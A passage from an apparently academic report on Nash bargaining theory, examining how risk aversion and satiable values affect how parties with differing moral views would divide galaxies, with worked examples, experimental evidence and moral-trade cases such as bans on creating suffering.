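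This is only an interpretation, since Nash's model contains no haggling and no chance of collapse. Volij and Winter find it odd that attitudes to risk should change the division when the agreement itself contains no gamble. Roth answered that each party is unsure what the other will do, and so faces a "strategic risk" of failing to agree. Volij and Winter reply that the probabilities behind this risk are outside the model, so their effect on the outcome is doubtful.

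In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) adds the risk that talks fail to the bargaining model. Two players each choose how tough to be. Being tougher gets a player a larger share if the talks succeed but makes the talks more likely to fail, in which case both players get nothing. The player with the larger share loses more if the talks fail and so has less reason to be tough. Two identical players therefore get half each, and a more risk-averse player gets less than half.

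How much less depends on the details of the game. In Rasmusen's simplest example, a player's share is its toughness divided by the players' total toughness, and the chance of failure is that total divided by 12. If one player has square root utility and the other has linear utility, the square root player gets about 41 per cent in this game, compared with 33 per cent in the Nash solution. Both shares are less than half, but somebody who finds Rasmusen's game more realistic should expect a smaller penalty for being modest.

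Fear of ruin can also make a party more dangerous. Foncel and Treich describe a conflict in which two parties turn some of their resources into weapons and the loser gets nothing. The party with more fear of ruin puts more resources into weapons and, if both contribute equally to the prize, is more likely to win. If failure to agree led to such a war, the modest party might expect to get more from it than its opponent would, and the assumption that both get zero without a deal would be wrong.

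### Why a more risk-averse party gets less

Suppose a more risk-averse party, with utility curve *v*, replaces the modest party. Being more risk-averse means *v*(*x*) = *k*(*u*(*x*)), where *k* is an increasing, concave function. We can set *k*(0) = 0, so that receiving nothing still has zero utility. The proof that the more risk-averse party gets a smaller share has two steps.

The first step shows that its fear of ruin is higher. A concave curve never rises above any of its tangents. The tangent to *k* at a point *t* has height *k*(*t*) − *t* × *k*′(*t*) when it reaches zero on the horizontal axis. Since *k*(0) = 0 can't be above the tangent, that height is at least zero, so

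*k*(*t*) ≥ *t* × *k*′(*t*).

The slope of *v* is *k*′(*u*) × *u*′, so its fear of ruin is

*v*/*v*′ = [*k*(*u*) / (*u* × *k*′(*u*))] × *u*/*u*′.

The inequality implies that the part in square brackets is at least 1, so the second party's fear of ruin is at least as high as the first party's at every share.

The second step compares the two parties' Nash shares. At the first party's Nash share, its fear of ruin equals 1 − *x*, so the second party's fear of ruin at that share is at least 1 − *x*. Reducing *x* lowers the second party's fear of ruin and raises 1 − *x*, so the second party's Nash share, where the two are equal, is the same or smaller. If *k* is strictly concave, it is strictly smaller. The argument also works when the opponent is risk-averse, with the opponent's fear of ruin in place of 1 − *x*.

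Taking the square root of a linear party's utility doubles its fear of ruin from *x* to 2*x*. The condition becomes 2*x* = 1 − *x*, and the party's share falls from a half to a third. Taking the square root again gives a fear of ruin of 4*x* and a share of a fifth. In general, a party with utility *x*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1, has a fear of ruin of *x*/*a* and receives *a*/(1 + *a*) of the resources.

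This formula fails if *a* is greater than 1, because the curve then bends upward. For Tomasik's imagined agent, who values a brain by the square of its size, it would give a share of two thirds and a product of gains of about 0.15. Tossing a coin for the whole universe would give each party an expected utility of 0.5, for a higher product of 0.25, so the Nash solution is the coin toss. Volij and Winter note that two risk-loving parties also toss a coin for everything, however much they love risk.

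### The shares of the four modest parties

The table applies the condition to the four modest curves and includes a linear party for comparison. Its figures, like the other worked examples about galaxies, are this report's own calculations. Readers can check each share by substituting it for *x* in *u*(*x*)/*u*′(*x*) = 1 − *x*.

| Curve | Nash share of resources | Satisfaction with that share | Satisfaction with an equal split |
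|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | 33.3% | 58% | 71% |
| Logarithmic | 8.1% | 82% | 95% |
| Smoothly saturating | 4.6% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Capped | 1% | 100% | 100% |

For the logarithmic curve, the condition is (*x* + 0.000001) × ln(1 + 1,000,000*x*) = 1 − *x*. This equation has no simple exact solution, but at *x* = 0.0813 both sides are about 0.919. For the saturating curve, the condition is e^(100*x*) = 101 − 100*x*, which holds at about *x* = 0.0457.

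The capped curve has a corner where the slope drops to zero, so the condition never holds exactly. Below the cap, the product is 100*x*(1 − *x*), which is still rising when *x* reaches 1 per cent. Above the cap, the product is 1 − *x*, which falls as *x* increases, so the maximum is at the corner.

The same reasoning applies to any cap up to half of all resources. A majority that wants only the Milky Way gets only that galaxy, so the Nash solution produces the highly unequal deal in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. If the cap is above half, the party gets half, just as a linear party would.

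The share of the universe a party gives up is a poor guide to how much satisfaction it loses. Compared with an equal split, the capped party gives up 49 per cent of the universe and loses nothing it wants. The saturating party gives up 45 per cent and loses about one percentage point of satisfaction. The logarithmic party gives up 42 per cent and loses 13 points, while the square root party loses the same 13 points by giving up only 17 per cent.

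Because utility is based on choices among gambles, the logarithmic party finds its Nash share as good as an 82 per cent chance of getting the whole universe, and an equal split as good as a 95 per cent chance. If it already owned half the universe, it would accept a 14 per cent chance of losing everything to avoid moving to its Nash share. The square root party would accept an 18 per cent chance. Both parties are risk-averse, so their willingness to take these risks shows that the move would be a large sacrifice. The saturating party would accept only about a 1 per cent chance, and the capped party would accept no risk at all.

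This is because the square root and logarithmic parties never stop wanting more. Each additional galaxy is worth less to them than the last, but there are billions of them. A capped party has no use for galaxies beyond its cap.

These results depend on the million in the logarithmic formula. With a thousand in its place, the party gets 16 per cent of resources and is 74 per cent satisfied. If its utility is instead the logarithm of one plus the number of galaxies it receives, it gets 4.6 per cent and is 87 per cent satisfied. The saturating party also gets 4.6 per cent but is 99 per cent satisfied, so a party's share alone doesn't show how well it has done.

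A party's satisfaction can change even if its share stays fixed. Suppose a new party has the same curve as the original logarithmic party up to 8.2 per cent of resources, and wants nothing beyond that. It still gets 8.1 per cent, because its curve is unchanged up to that point and removing the value of larger shares can't make them more attractive. But it is over 99.9 per cent satisfied, while the logarithmic party is 82 per cent satisfied. The Nash solution gives both parties the same share, although only the logarithmic party would gain much from another 8 billion galaxies.

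Something similar happens to the party from the previous section that gets 90 per cent of its satisfaction from a hundredth of the universe and the rest from a linear goal. If its satisfaction also rises linearly up to that first hundredth, its Nash share is exactly 1 per cent, so it gets nothing for the linear goal. It would receive more only if the linear goal provided more than half of its total satisfaction.

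### Curves that the theorem can't rank

The theorem ranks two parties only when one party's curve is a concave transformation of the other's. Foncel and Treich show that a weaker condition is enough for one party to have more fear of ruin at every level of wealth. The transformation *k* only has to be one for which *k*(*t*)/*t* falls as *t* rises. Both conditions rank power curves such as *x*^0.5 and *x*^0.3 the same way.

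Even the weaker condition doesn't rank the logarithmic and capped parties. Below 1 per cent of resources, the capped party has the same fear of ruin as a linear party, and the logarithmic party has much more. Above 1 per cent, the capped party has no use for extra resources, so it won't take any risk to get them.

Whether the capped party or the logarithmic party gets the larger share therefore depends on how much there is to divide. When each bargains with a linear opponent over the whole universe, the capped party gets 1 per cent and the logarithmic party gets 8.1 per cent. If only half a per cent of the universe is available, the capped party is effectively linear and gets half of it, while the logarithmic party gets 13 per cent of it.

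A single answer about a gamble is no better as a guide to a party's Nash share. The party with utility *x*^0.131 gives the same answer as the capped party about a coin toss between everything and nothing. But its Nash share is 11.6 per cent, more than eleven times the capped party's, and it is only 75 per cent satisfied.

Rausser and Simon give an exact test for how any two parties with smooth concave utility curves would fare against the same opponent. The test compares the two parties' fears of ruin at the division the first party would reach with that opponent. The second party would get more than the first if its fear of ruin there is lower, and less if it is higher. If the second party is more averse than the first to all gambles over outcomes worse than that division, it always gets less, however it values better outcomes.

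*Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution* (Peters 2021) gives an example of how much a party's fear of bad outcomes can reduce its share. Two parties with linear utility divide one unit equally. The first party's utility then changes so that it falls five times as fast below a quarter of a unit, and nothing else changes. Its share drops from a half to a quarter. Its original share was twice the level where the steeper losses begin, but a breakdown would now be much worse for it.

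Because of the same dependence on bad outcomes, a party that looks more risk-averse can also do better. Rausser and Simon show that for almost any bargainer, and any sufficiently small floor above zero, there is a second bargainer who is more averse to every gamble that never gives less than the floor, yet gets a larger share against every opponent. They call the second bargainer "almost globally" more risk-averse.

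For example, suppose a party's utility is linear up to 1 per cent of resources and then follows *x*^0.49, shifted down so that the two parts join smoothly. This party is slightly more averse than the square root party to every gamble whose outcomes all lie between 1 per cent and everything. But it gets about 35 per cent of the universe from a linear opponent, more than the square root party's 33 per cent, because the first hundredth matters less to it and it has less to fear from ruin.

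Predicting a party's share therefore requires knowing mostly how it values small amounts. How much it values its first few galaxies can change the result a great deal, but its ten-billionth may have no effect.

### More than two parties

Nash's axioms extend to any number of parties. The solution maximises the product of all their gains and, as Rasmusen notes, gives each of *n* identical parties 1/*n* of the total. *Risk sensitivity in bargaining with more than two participants* (Nielsen 1984) examines the effect of greater risk aversion in such bargains.

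The two-party result also holds for more than two parties if they are only dividing a resource, get nothing without agreement and each care only about their own share. At the Nash solution, they all have the same fear of ruin. If they didn't, moving a little of the resource from a party with more fear of ruin to one with less would raise the product. When one party becomes more risk-averse, its fear of ruin rises above everyone else's, so resources must move from it to the others until all are equal again. It gets less and each of the others gets more.

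For power curves, the shares are proportional to the exponents. A square root party that bargains with two linear parties gets 20 per cent, and they get 40 per cent each. It gets half as much as a linear party, as it did with one opponent.

The other curves are less regular. With nine linear opponents, the logarithmic party gets only 1.2 per cent of the universe and is 68 per cent satisfied, whereas an equal share of a tenth would satisfy it 83 per cent. The capped party still gets its 1 per cent, and the nine others get 11 per cent each. But with 199 linear opponents, the 1 per cent that the capped party wants is twice an equal share. Everyone gets half a per cent, which leaves the capped party only half satisfied.

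The division also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose nine people have the same square root values and pool their resources, while a tenth has linear values. If the nine bargain as one party, they get a third of the universe. If each counts as a separate party, the Nash product includes their utility nine times, and their pool gets 82 per cent. Nash's axioms don't determine which count is right, and in this case the count affects the division far more than the shape of the utility curve does.

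When parties care about what others do with their shares, greater risk aversion in one party may not benefit all the others. Suppose one party wants to build many gardens, a second wants the same gardens just as much, and a third wants the galaxies for something else. All three have linear utility. If gardens get a share *x*, the Nash product is *x* × *x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two thirds. If the first party becomes more risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of *x*, gardens get only 60 per cent. The third party gains, but the second loses because it also wants gardens.

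## Checking whether the result applies

The shares in the previous section assume that the agreement contains no gamble, that both parties follow expected utility theory, and that they settle everything in one bargain with the outcome given by Nash's rule. Rausser and Simon call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile" even within Nash's framework. Outside it, a party with square root utility, which gets a third of the universe against a linear opponent under Nash's rule, can sometimes do as well as a linear party would in its place, or better.

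### Deals that can leave a party worse off

Roth and Rothblum found that risk aversion can help a party if an agreement might leave it worse off than having no agreement. The more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept the risk, and the other party has to offer them to get a deal.

Suppose two parties can send a joint expedition to a distant cluster of galaxies. The first party safely owns resources equal to a tenth of the cluster and would have to commit all of them to the expedition. The second has nothing to lose. The expedition succeeds with probability one half, in which case the parties divide the cluster. Otherwise, both end up with nothing.

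If the first party is linear and would receive a share *x* on success, it gains *x*/2 − 0.1 compared with staying at home, and the second party gains (1 − *x*)/2. The product of these gains is largest when *x* is 0.6. If the first party has square root utility instead, its gain is √*x*/2 − √0.1, and the product is largest when *x* is about 0.68, so risk aversion raises its share.

The reason is that the linear party would join the expedition for anything above a fifth of the cluster, while the square root party needs more than two fifths. The square root party's greater fear of the talks collapsing still lowers its share, but here its higher minimum raises it by more. If it had to commit resources worth only a hundredth of the cluster, it would get 42 per cent, compared with a linear party's 51 per cent. The two effects cancel out when the commitment is worth about 4.7 per cent of the cluster.

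Too much caution makes the deal impossible. A party with utility *x*^0.25 would want 1.6 times the whole cluster in return for risking its tenth, so it refuses. A capped party also refuses if its cap is a tenth of the cluster or less, because it already has all it wants.

The parties can also often avoid this kind of risk. Suppose the second party is linear and owns enough elsewhere to promise the first a fixed payment whether or not the expedition succeeds. In the Nash solution, the first party then gets a sure 0.28 of a cluster if its utility is square root and 0.30 if it is linear, so risk aversion is a disadvantage again. Both sides prefer this deal to one where the square root party takes a 50 per cent chance of 0.68. Roth and Rothblum's exception therefore matters mainly for risks that nobody can insure. The risk that aliens have already settled some galaxies is uninsurable only if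 no party has enough safe resources to cover the loss.

### Timid parties under Yaari's theory

Volij and Winter asked what would happen if risk aversion did not depend on the value of extra resources. They used the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk, in which utility is proportional to the amount received and a party's caution affects only how it weights probabilities.

For example, a timid party might weight a chance *p* of receiving everything at *p*². It would then value a coin toss for the whole universe the same as a guaranteed quarter of it. The square root party would too, and the two agree about every gamble between everything and nothing. They differ when the worse outcome is better than nothing. In place of a coin toss between a quarter of the universe and all of it, the square root party would accept a sure 56 per cent and the timid party a sure 44 per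 cent. The timid party accepts less because it counts in full the quarter it is certain to get, but gives the other three quarters a weight of only one quarter.

Against a linear opponent, the timid party gets half the universe, whereas the square root party would get a third. A sure share *x* is worth *x* to the timid party, so the product of gains is *x*(1 − *x*), as it is for two linear parties. Lotteries don't change this, because the timid party never values a lottery above its average share. Volij and Winter prove that under the dual theory two risk-averse parties divide the total equally, however risk-averse each is.

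Attitudes to risk matter in their model when the outcome is random, which happens if both parties like risk. Suppose each party gives a chance *p* of winning everything a weight of √*p*. The Nash solution is then a lottery that gives each an even chance. If one party becomes fonder of risk and uses *p*^0.25 instead, the Nash solution gives that party only a one-third chance. So liking risk more is a disadvantage, whereas under expected utility theory it makes no difference when both parties are risk-loving.

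This helps the person from the earlier comparison who values the last galaxy as much as the first but can't bear the thought of losing them all. It doesn't help somebody who has no use for the later galaxies, because Yaari's theory can't represent satiable values. In that theory, every extra unit of resources adds the same amount of value. A theory with separate curves for value and for caution could describe both people, but caution might still affect how they divide resources when no risk is involved. Volij and Winter cite work by Zvi Safra and Itzhak Zilcha that found no general rule for a wide family of such theories and included an example in which a party loses because its opponent became more risk-averse.

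Even the timid party is safe only if the talks themselves carry no risk. Volij and Winter also consider talks that have a fixed chance of ending for good whenever someone rejects an offer. The timid party values a share *x* received with probability *q* at *x* × *q*². The square root party values it at √*x* × *q*, the square root of that number, so the two parties rank all such prospects identically and bargain the same way. Against a linear opponent, the timid party's share falls from a half to about a third when the chance of a breakdown after each rejection is small.

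### Taking turns, waiting and holding out

In the best-known model of bargaining, published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two parties take turns proposing a division, and each rejection causes a delay that both dislike.

Suppose each round of delay reduces a party's utility by 1 per cent. A linear party will accept 99 per cent of what it could get by making the next proposal itself. A square root party will accept less, 98 per cent, because losing 2 per cent of its resources reduces its utility by only 1 per cent. In equilibrium, the square root party gets 33.7 per cent of the total if it makes the first proposal and 33 per cent if the linear party does. Both figures approach a third, the Nash share, as the loss from delay shrinks. Roth proved in 1985 that greater risk aversion is a disadvantage in this game too.

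However, nobody in the example gambles. The square root party does badly because it would give up more to avoid waiting. Osborne points out in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* that a player's opponent in Rubinstein's game would be no better off if the player became more risk-averse but kept the same preferences over sure outcomes and their timing.

Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008), in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, solved the game exactly for a large class of utility curves and found a case in which greater risk aversion gets a player a larger share. One player has an outside income of 0.95 per period, the other has linear utility and no income, and both discount the future by about 1 per cent per period. If the first player also has linear utility, it gets only 2 per cent of the total, because each delay reduces the value of its utility from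 income as well as its utility from the deal. As this player becomes more risk-averse, its share rises to about 4 per cent.

They trace the conflict with Roth's theorem to his assumption that a player's utility from a zero share is always zero. Their utility curves break this assumption in a way that makes delay less harmful to the more risk-averse player. A player with linear utility who expects a 3 per cent share would give up about 0.97 per cent of the total to avoid a round of delay, while one of their highly risk-averse players expecting the same share would give up about 0.76 per cent. The counterexample is sound, but its more risk-averse player is also more patient, and more patient players do better in this game.

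Osborne's own model changes the procedure more drastically. Two parties could share a steady flow of output until a fixed deadline, but each begins by demanding more than half of it. They can't propose a compromise. Each can only give in to the other's demand or wait, and nothing is produced while both wait. Neither party knows exactly how risk-averse the other is, but more risk-averse parties give in earlier.

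If all the bargainers come from a single population and some of them become more risk-averse, the bolder ones gain, as Nash's theory would suggest. But if the two sides come from separate populations, greater risk aversion on one side hurts the bolder members of the other. In equilibrium, each side has to give in just often enough that its opponents are willing to keep waiting, and more cautious opponents need a higher chance of winning soon before they will wait. For example, suppose each side demands 80 per cent of the flow. If everyone on the second side has linear utility, the probability that the first side gives in by half-time must be 21 per cent. If everyone on the second side has square root utility, it must be 29 per cent.

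When each side contains many kinds of people, the first side's cautious members now give in sooner, so its bolder members face the second side earlier. The bolder members need less encouragement to wait, so the second side gives in more slowly, and the bolder members do worse than before.

Parties with rival views about how galaxies should be used are more like two populations than one, so the reversed result is the relevant one. But if they could offer each other any number of galaxies, they would have little reason to bargain under rules that forbid compromise. Osborne concludes that an opponent's risk aversion can help or hurt a bargainer, depending on how the negotiation is structured.

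In Rasmusen's model, tougher bargaining makes the talks more likely to fail. A party with square root utility gets 41 per cent of the resources in a successful deal with a linear opponent, but its caution also lowers the chance of failure, from 50 per cent with two linear parties to 41 per cent. If failed talks count as zero, replacing a linear party with a square root party lowers that side's average share from 25 to 24 per cent of the total and raises the linear opponent's from 25 to 34 per cent. Most of the opponent's gain comes from talks that would otherwise have failed.

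### Dividing the universe a slice at a time

In all these models, the parties divide everything in a single deal, but real parties might divide nearby galaxies first and leave more distant ones until ships can reach them. Grech and Tejada (2018), in *Divide the dollar and conquer more*, studied Nash bargaining over several rounds. Each round adds more of the resource, and if the parties fail to agree, they keep what they received in earlier rounds. Grech and Tejada prove that as the amount added each round becomes very small, each party ends up with about half of the total, almost regardless of how risk-averse either is.

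The square root party shows why. Suppose it already has *a* from earlier rounds and is bargaining with a linear party over a new slice of size *e*. If it takes *z* of the slice, the product of gains is

(√(*a* + *z*) − √*a*) × (*e* − *z*).

In the opening round *a* is zero, so the party gets a third of the slice, as it would in a single bargain over everything. Once *a* is much larger than the slice, the party's utility curve is almost straight over the range of amounts it could gain. The first factor is then close to *z*/(2√*a*), so the product is nearly proportional to *z*(*e* − *z*), which is largest when the parties split the slice equally. If the slices are equal in size, the party gets 33 per cent of the first, 45 per cent of the second and over 49 per cent of the tenth.

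If staged talks collapse, a party loses only the slice being negotiated, rather than everything as in a single bargain. A party that already has a comfortable amount can then be almost as stubborn about one more slice as a party with linear utility.

The table gives the total share each of the four modest parties would get from a linear opponent when the universe is divided into equal slices.

| Curve | One bargain | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
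|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 33.3% | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Logarithmic | 8.1% | 41.7% | 48.9% |
| Smoothly saturating | 4.6% | 21.8% | 44.3% |
| Capped | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The capped party gets no benefit from staged talks. Once it has 1 per cent of the universe, it gains nothing from having more, so its opponent takes the rest. The smoothly saturating party gets nearly ten times as much of the universe from 100 rounds as from a single bargain, although the single bargain would already have left it 99 per cent satisfied. Its linear opponent loses 40 per cent of the universe as a result.

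Dividing space in stages therefore undoes most of the penalty for having a concave utility curve, but it can do so by giving a party billions of galaxies it barely wants. Grech and Tejada also show that the more risk-averse party never gets more than half this way. That party can't lose from more rounds if its opponent's absolute risk aversion doesn't rise with wealth, which is true of an opponent with linear utility.

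The parties would disagree about the timetable. A linear party that expected a hundred rounds could refuse to sign anything until the negotiations covered the whole universe, and Nash's rule doesn't determine whether it would succeed. The result also holds only if earlier agreements are secure. If a quarrel over the fiftieth slice could start a war over the first forty-nine, the square root party would again be risking everything it had, and its total share would return to a third.

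Treating each round as a separate Nash bargain also leaves out the gains a party expects from later rounds. In Grech and Tejada's model, a party's fallback in each round is only what it has already received. But parties who fail to agree about one slice will usually still expect to bargain over the next, and a party that looked ahead would take this into account.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments support the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage, but the effects are fairly small. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments to test the main game-theoretic models, including their prediction that risk aversion need not be a disadvantage when an agreement could turn out worse than disagreement. The results supported the models, though the summary of a 1985 version of the paper describes the support as modest. For payoffs of the size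 used, the effects of risk aversion may have been smaller than those of focal points, which are divisions that stand out to both players for some reason other than their preferences.

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports a more recent experiment, in which two players bargain over an uncertain total. They agree in advance on a fixed payment for one player. The other, the residual claimant, gets whatever is left when the total becomes known, and so bears all the risk. The residual claimant's position is similar to that of a company that pays fixed wages and keeps the profits.

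The experiment tested White's 2008 theory, in which bearing the risk can be an advantage. Suppose a square root party is the residual claimant and its opponent is linear. If the total is certain to be 1, the Nash solution pays the opponent 0.67 and leaves the square root party 0.33. If the total is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4, the payment falls to 0.52, so the square root party keeps 0.48 on average. It dislikes the uncertainty, but it values this position as much as a certain 0.37, so it is better off than with the 0.33 it keeps when the total is certain.

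This happens because risk lowers the party's fear of ruin. When the total might be small, the party's average utility from the deal is lower, so it has less to lose if the talks fail. An extra unit is also worth more to it on average, because a unit is especially valuable when little is left. Both changes make the party bargain harder. Being more risk-averse than other residual claimants is still a disadvantage, since a linear party in the same role would keep 0.5 on average. In White's theory, though, a risk-averse party may gain from taking on a risk, roughly whenever it is more risk-averse than its opponent.

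Embrey and his co-authors recruited 48 students at Maastricht University for the first study. Each student kept the same role for ten rounds and bargained with changing partners over a total that averaged €20. A pair had four minutes to agree on the fixed payment and could send only offers and acceptances. If they failed, both got nothing. The researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen round. Afterwards, they estimated each student's risk aversion from the sure amounts the student considered as good as various lotteries.

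| Possible totals, equally likely | Average agreed payment | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% |

Residual claimants got compensation for their risk, as White's theory predicts. More risk-averse players also got worse deals in both roles. Across all the totals, a fixed-payment player with square root utility agreed to an estimated €1 or so less than one with linear utility, and a residual claimant with square root utility gave away about 50 cents more than one with linear utility. These differences are much smaller than the Nash solution predicts. When the total is certain to be €20 and the opponent has linear utility, the solution gives a player with square root utility about €3.30 less than a player with linear utility.

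When the total was certain, the case the basic theorem covers, nearly all agreements were equal splits and differences in risk aversion hardly mattered. The Nash predictions fitted better when the total was very uncertain, although fixed payments were still lower on average than predicted.

In the experiment, the less risk-averse residual claimants benefited from bearing the risk, whereas the theory predicts that the more risk-averse ones should. Those in the less risk-averse half of the scale gained the equivalent of a sure 63 cents per agreement when the total was uncertain. For the more risk-averse, the estimate was a loss of 60 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Embrey and colleagues suggest that the fixed-payment players couldn't see how risk-averse their partners were and so compensated all of them for an average dislike of risk, which would overpay the less risk-averse. Fixed-payment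 players, especially the more risk-averse ones, also demanded less and made larger concessions when the total was uncertain.

These gains exclude failed talks. If we count failures as zero and use the average value of each total, a residual claimant's expected earnings were about €9.10 with the riskiest total and €9.45 with the certain one. The players seem to have disagreed about what was fair. For the riskiest total, the average payment considered fair was €9.58 among fixed-payment players and €8.06 among residual claimants. The average agreement was between the two.

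In a second study, with different students, residual claimants chose between two totals before each of the last five rounds. They picked the safer one about two thirds of the time, but slightly more than half took the risk when the choice was between a guaranteed €20 and a total with three possible values. Of the risky alternatives to a guaranteed total, only this one could still come out at €20, which would give each player €10 in an equal split. Bargaining was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to fail when pairs bargained over the riskier total. The published version, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2021), again found compensation for risk and gains that went to the wrong people.

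Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that being in need weakens a person's bargaining position. In *Gotta' Have Money to Make Money?*, Hardy, Kagy and Song (2019) bargained over purchase prices with owners of very small businesses in Ghana and found that poorer owners agreed to significantly lower prices. The pattern also held when they compared the same owner at two different times. They found a similar effect in a computerised experiment with the same people, in which they randomly varied how much money each person began with.

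Diminishing returns explain this in the same way as they explain staged bargaining. A party with square root utility that starts with nothing gets a third of the resources it is dividing with a linear opponent. If it already securely owns an amount equal to those resources, it gets 48 per cent of them. A modest party that starts with a secure galaxy or two may therefore have little to fear from an aggressive opponent, provided it regards those galaxies as large compared with what the parties are dividing.

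### From twenty euros to galaxies

Studies like these can show how people negotiate when their preferences differ, and they give some reason to expect an equal split to attract people even when their utility curves predict an unequal one. They can also show how often talks fail when the parties have different ideas of fairness. Nash's theory rules out such failures by assuming efficiency. These findings are about human negotiators, and would apply to bargaining over galaxies only if the people or institutions involved behaved similarly.

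They are much less informative about value systems, because the risk aversion that researchers measure with €20 is probably not the kind that satiable values produce. Somebody with €20,000 and square root utility in their total wealth should value a coin toss between €20 and nothing at only about a tenth of a cent less than a sure €10. In the laboratory, researchers would assign square root utility to a student who values the same toss at a sure €5. The student's answer may reflect how they feel about losing a coin toss, but the main reason for it can't be that the second €10 is so much less useful to them than the first.

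The students in Maastricht also had uses for more than €5. An experimenter could create satiable preferences artificially by paying one player for each token up to a limit and nothing beyond it. If the opponent knew about the limit, the test would show whether people give the easily satisfied player only what it can use, as the Nash solution requires, or insist on an equal split that includes tokens the player can't use. The test wouldn't show how many galaxies are enough for a common-sense utopia.

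Bargainers may also be less drawn to an equal split when dividing galaxies than when dividing euros. Two students dividing €20 have one obvious equal split, but galaxies have at least two, one that counts each person equally and one that counts each moral view equally.

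## Bargaining over how resources are used

So far, each party has cared only about how much it gets, so the capped party wants nothing more once it has its 1 per cent of the universe. But most moral views also concern what others do with their share. Someone who thinks torture is wrong still objects to it in a galaxy that belongs to someone else.

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) distinguishes moral preferences from ordinary tastes. If you like blueberries, you benefit when other people prefer raspberries, because you can swap your raspberries for their blueberries. But someone who thinks eating meat is wrong would rather everyone agreed, and any deal with a meat-eater is second best.

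Such deals can still be worth making. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat, which is a small inconvenience to him, and Victoria starts giving 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Paul doesn't think animals matter, and Victoria wouldn't give that much for the sake of the poor alone, but each prefers the world with the deal.

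Countries make similar trades. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then. The buyer doesn't need to own the forest, as long as the owner leaves it standing.

Besides trading on different attitudes to risk, a modest party can ask for particular places or for early use of resources. Forethought mentions groups that might want habitable rocky planets, unusually beautiful regions or our own solar system, and others that want resources soon enough to benefit people alive today. A patient total utilitarian has little reason to care which galaxies it gets, so it can grant most of these requests while giving up little that it values. Requests are harder to grant when two parties want the same thing. If two modest parties both insist on the Milky Way,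 for example, no number of distant galaxies will settle the dispute.

### Trading galaxies for a ban

Tomasik expects that many factions might want to run learning algorithms that involve suffering. Negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, could give stars and planets they would otherwise have controlled to factions that agree to use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't involve suffering.

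To see how much such a party could get, suppose the capped party still gets half its utility from its own 1 per cent of the universe. The other half now comes from a ban on creating suffering, and rises in proportion to the share of the universe the ban covers. The ban reduces the value of each galaxy it covers by a fraction *c* for the resource-hungry party.

If each party already owns half the universe, the modest party is 75 per cent satisfied, because it has all the galaxies it wants and the use it wants banned doesn't occur in its own half. It can offer the other party 49 per cent of the universe in exchange for a complete ban. The remaining 1 per cent still contains all the galaxies it wants, so the trade satisfies it fully. If the ban reduces the value of resources to the resource-hungry party by a tenth (*c* = 0.1), that party's 99 per cent of the universe is worth 89 per cent to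 it, compared with 50 per cent before.

The modest party can also get a ban if it owns nothing beforehand. Suppose both parties have zero utility if the talks fail, and let *b* be the fraction of the universe that the ban covers. The modest party takes its 1 per cent, because this provides half of everything it wants and costs its opponent very little. Its utility is then (1 + *b*)/2 and its opponent's is 0.99(1 − *cb*), so the Nash solution maximises

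(1 + *b*)(1 − *cb*).

Widening the ban slightly raises the first factor at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of *c*. The product therefore changes at the rate

(1 − *cb*) − *c*(1 + *b*) = 1 − *c* − 2*cb*,

which is positive until *b* reaches (1 − *c*)/(2*c*). When *c* is one third, this equals 1. For any smaller *c*, the product is still rising when the ban covers everything, so the Nash solution is a full ban. For a larger *c*, the ban covers a fraction (1 − *c*)/(2*c*) of resources.

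| Cost of the ban, *c* | Share of the universe covered | Modest party's satisfaction | Resource-hungry party's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 56% | 89% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 99% |

The resource-hungry party does worst when a full ban would reduce its utility by a third. It then loses about as much as if it had given a third of the universe to the modest party, which wants to own only a hundredth of it. This happens because a full ban would double the modest party's utility, and Nash's rule gives that a lot of weight.

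A party that cares more about its own galaxies gets less of a ban, because it has more to lose if the talks fail. If a fraction *w* of its utility depends on the ban and the rest on its 1 per cent, the same calculation gives a full ban only when *c* is at most *w*/(1 + *w*). That limit is 47 per cent when *w* is 0.9 and 9 per cent when *w* is 0.1.

The calculation also assumes that if the talks fail, the modest party gets neither its galaxies nor anything like a ban, which might be wrong. If failure meant a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to create suffering, so the modest party would have half of what it wants. With that fallback, the product to maximise is *b*(1 − *cb*), and the modest party gets a full ban whenever *c* is at most a half.

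A partial ban can work better if it includes exemptions. Tomasik describes a legislature that lets a robotics company keep using a painful training algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Suppose the ban would lose the resource-hungry party half of a galaxy's value on average, with losses spread evenly from nothing in some galaxies to everything in others. If the ban applies first where the loss is smallest, it covers 55 per cent of the universe under the Nash solution instead of 50 per cent, and the resource-hungry party is 84 per cent satisfied instead of 74 per cent.

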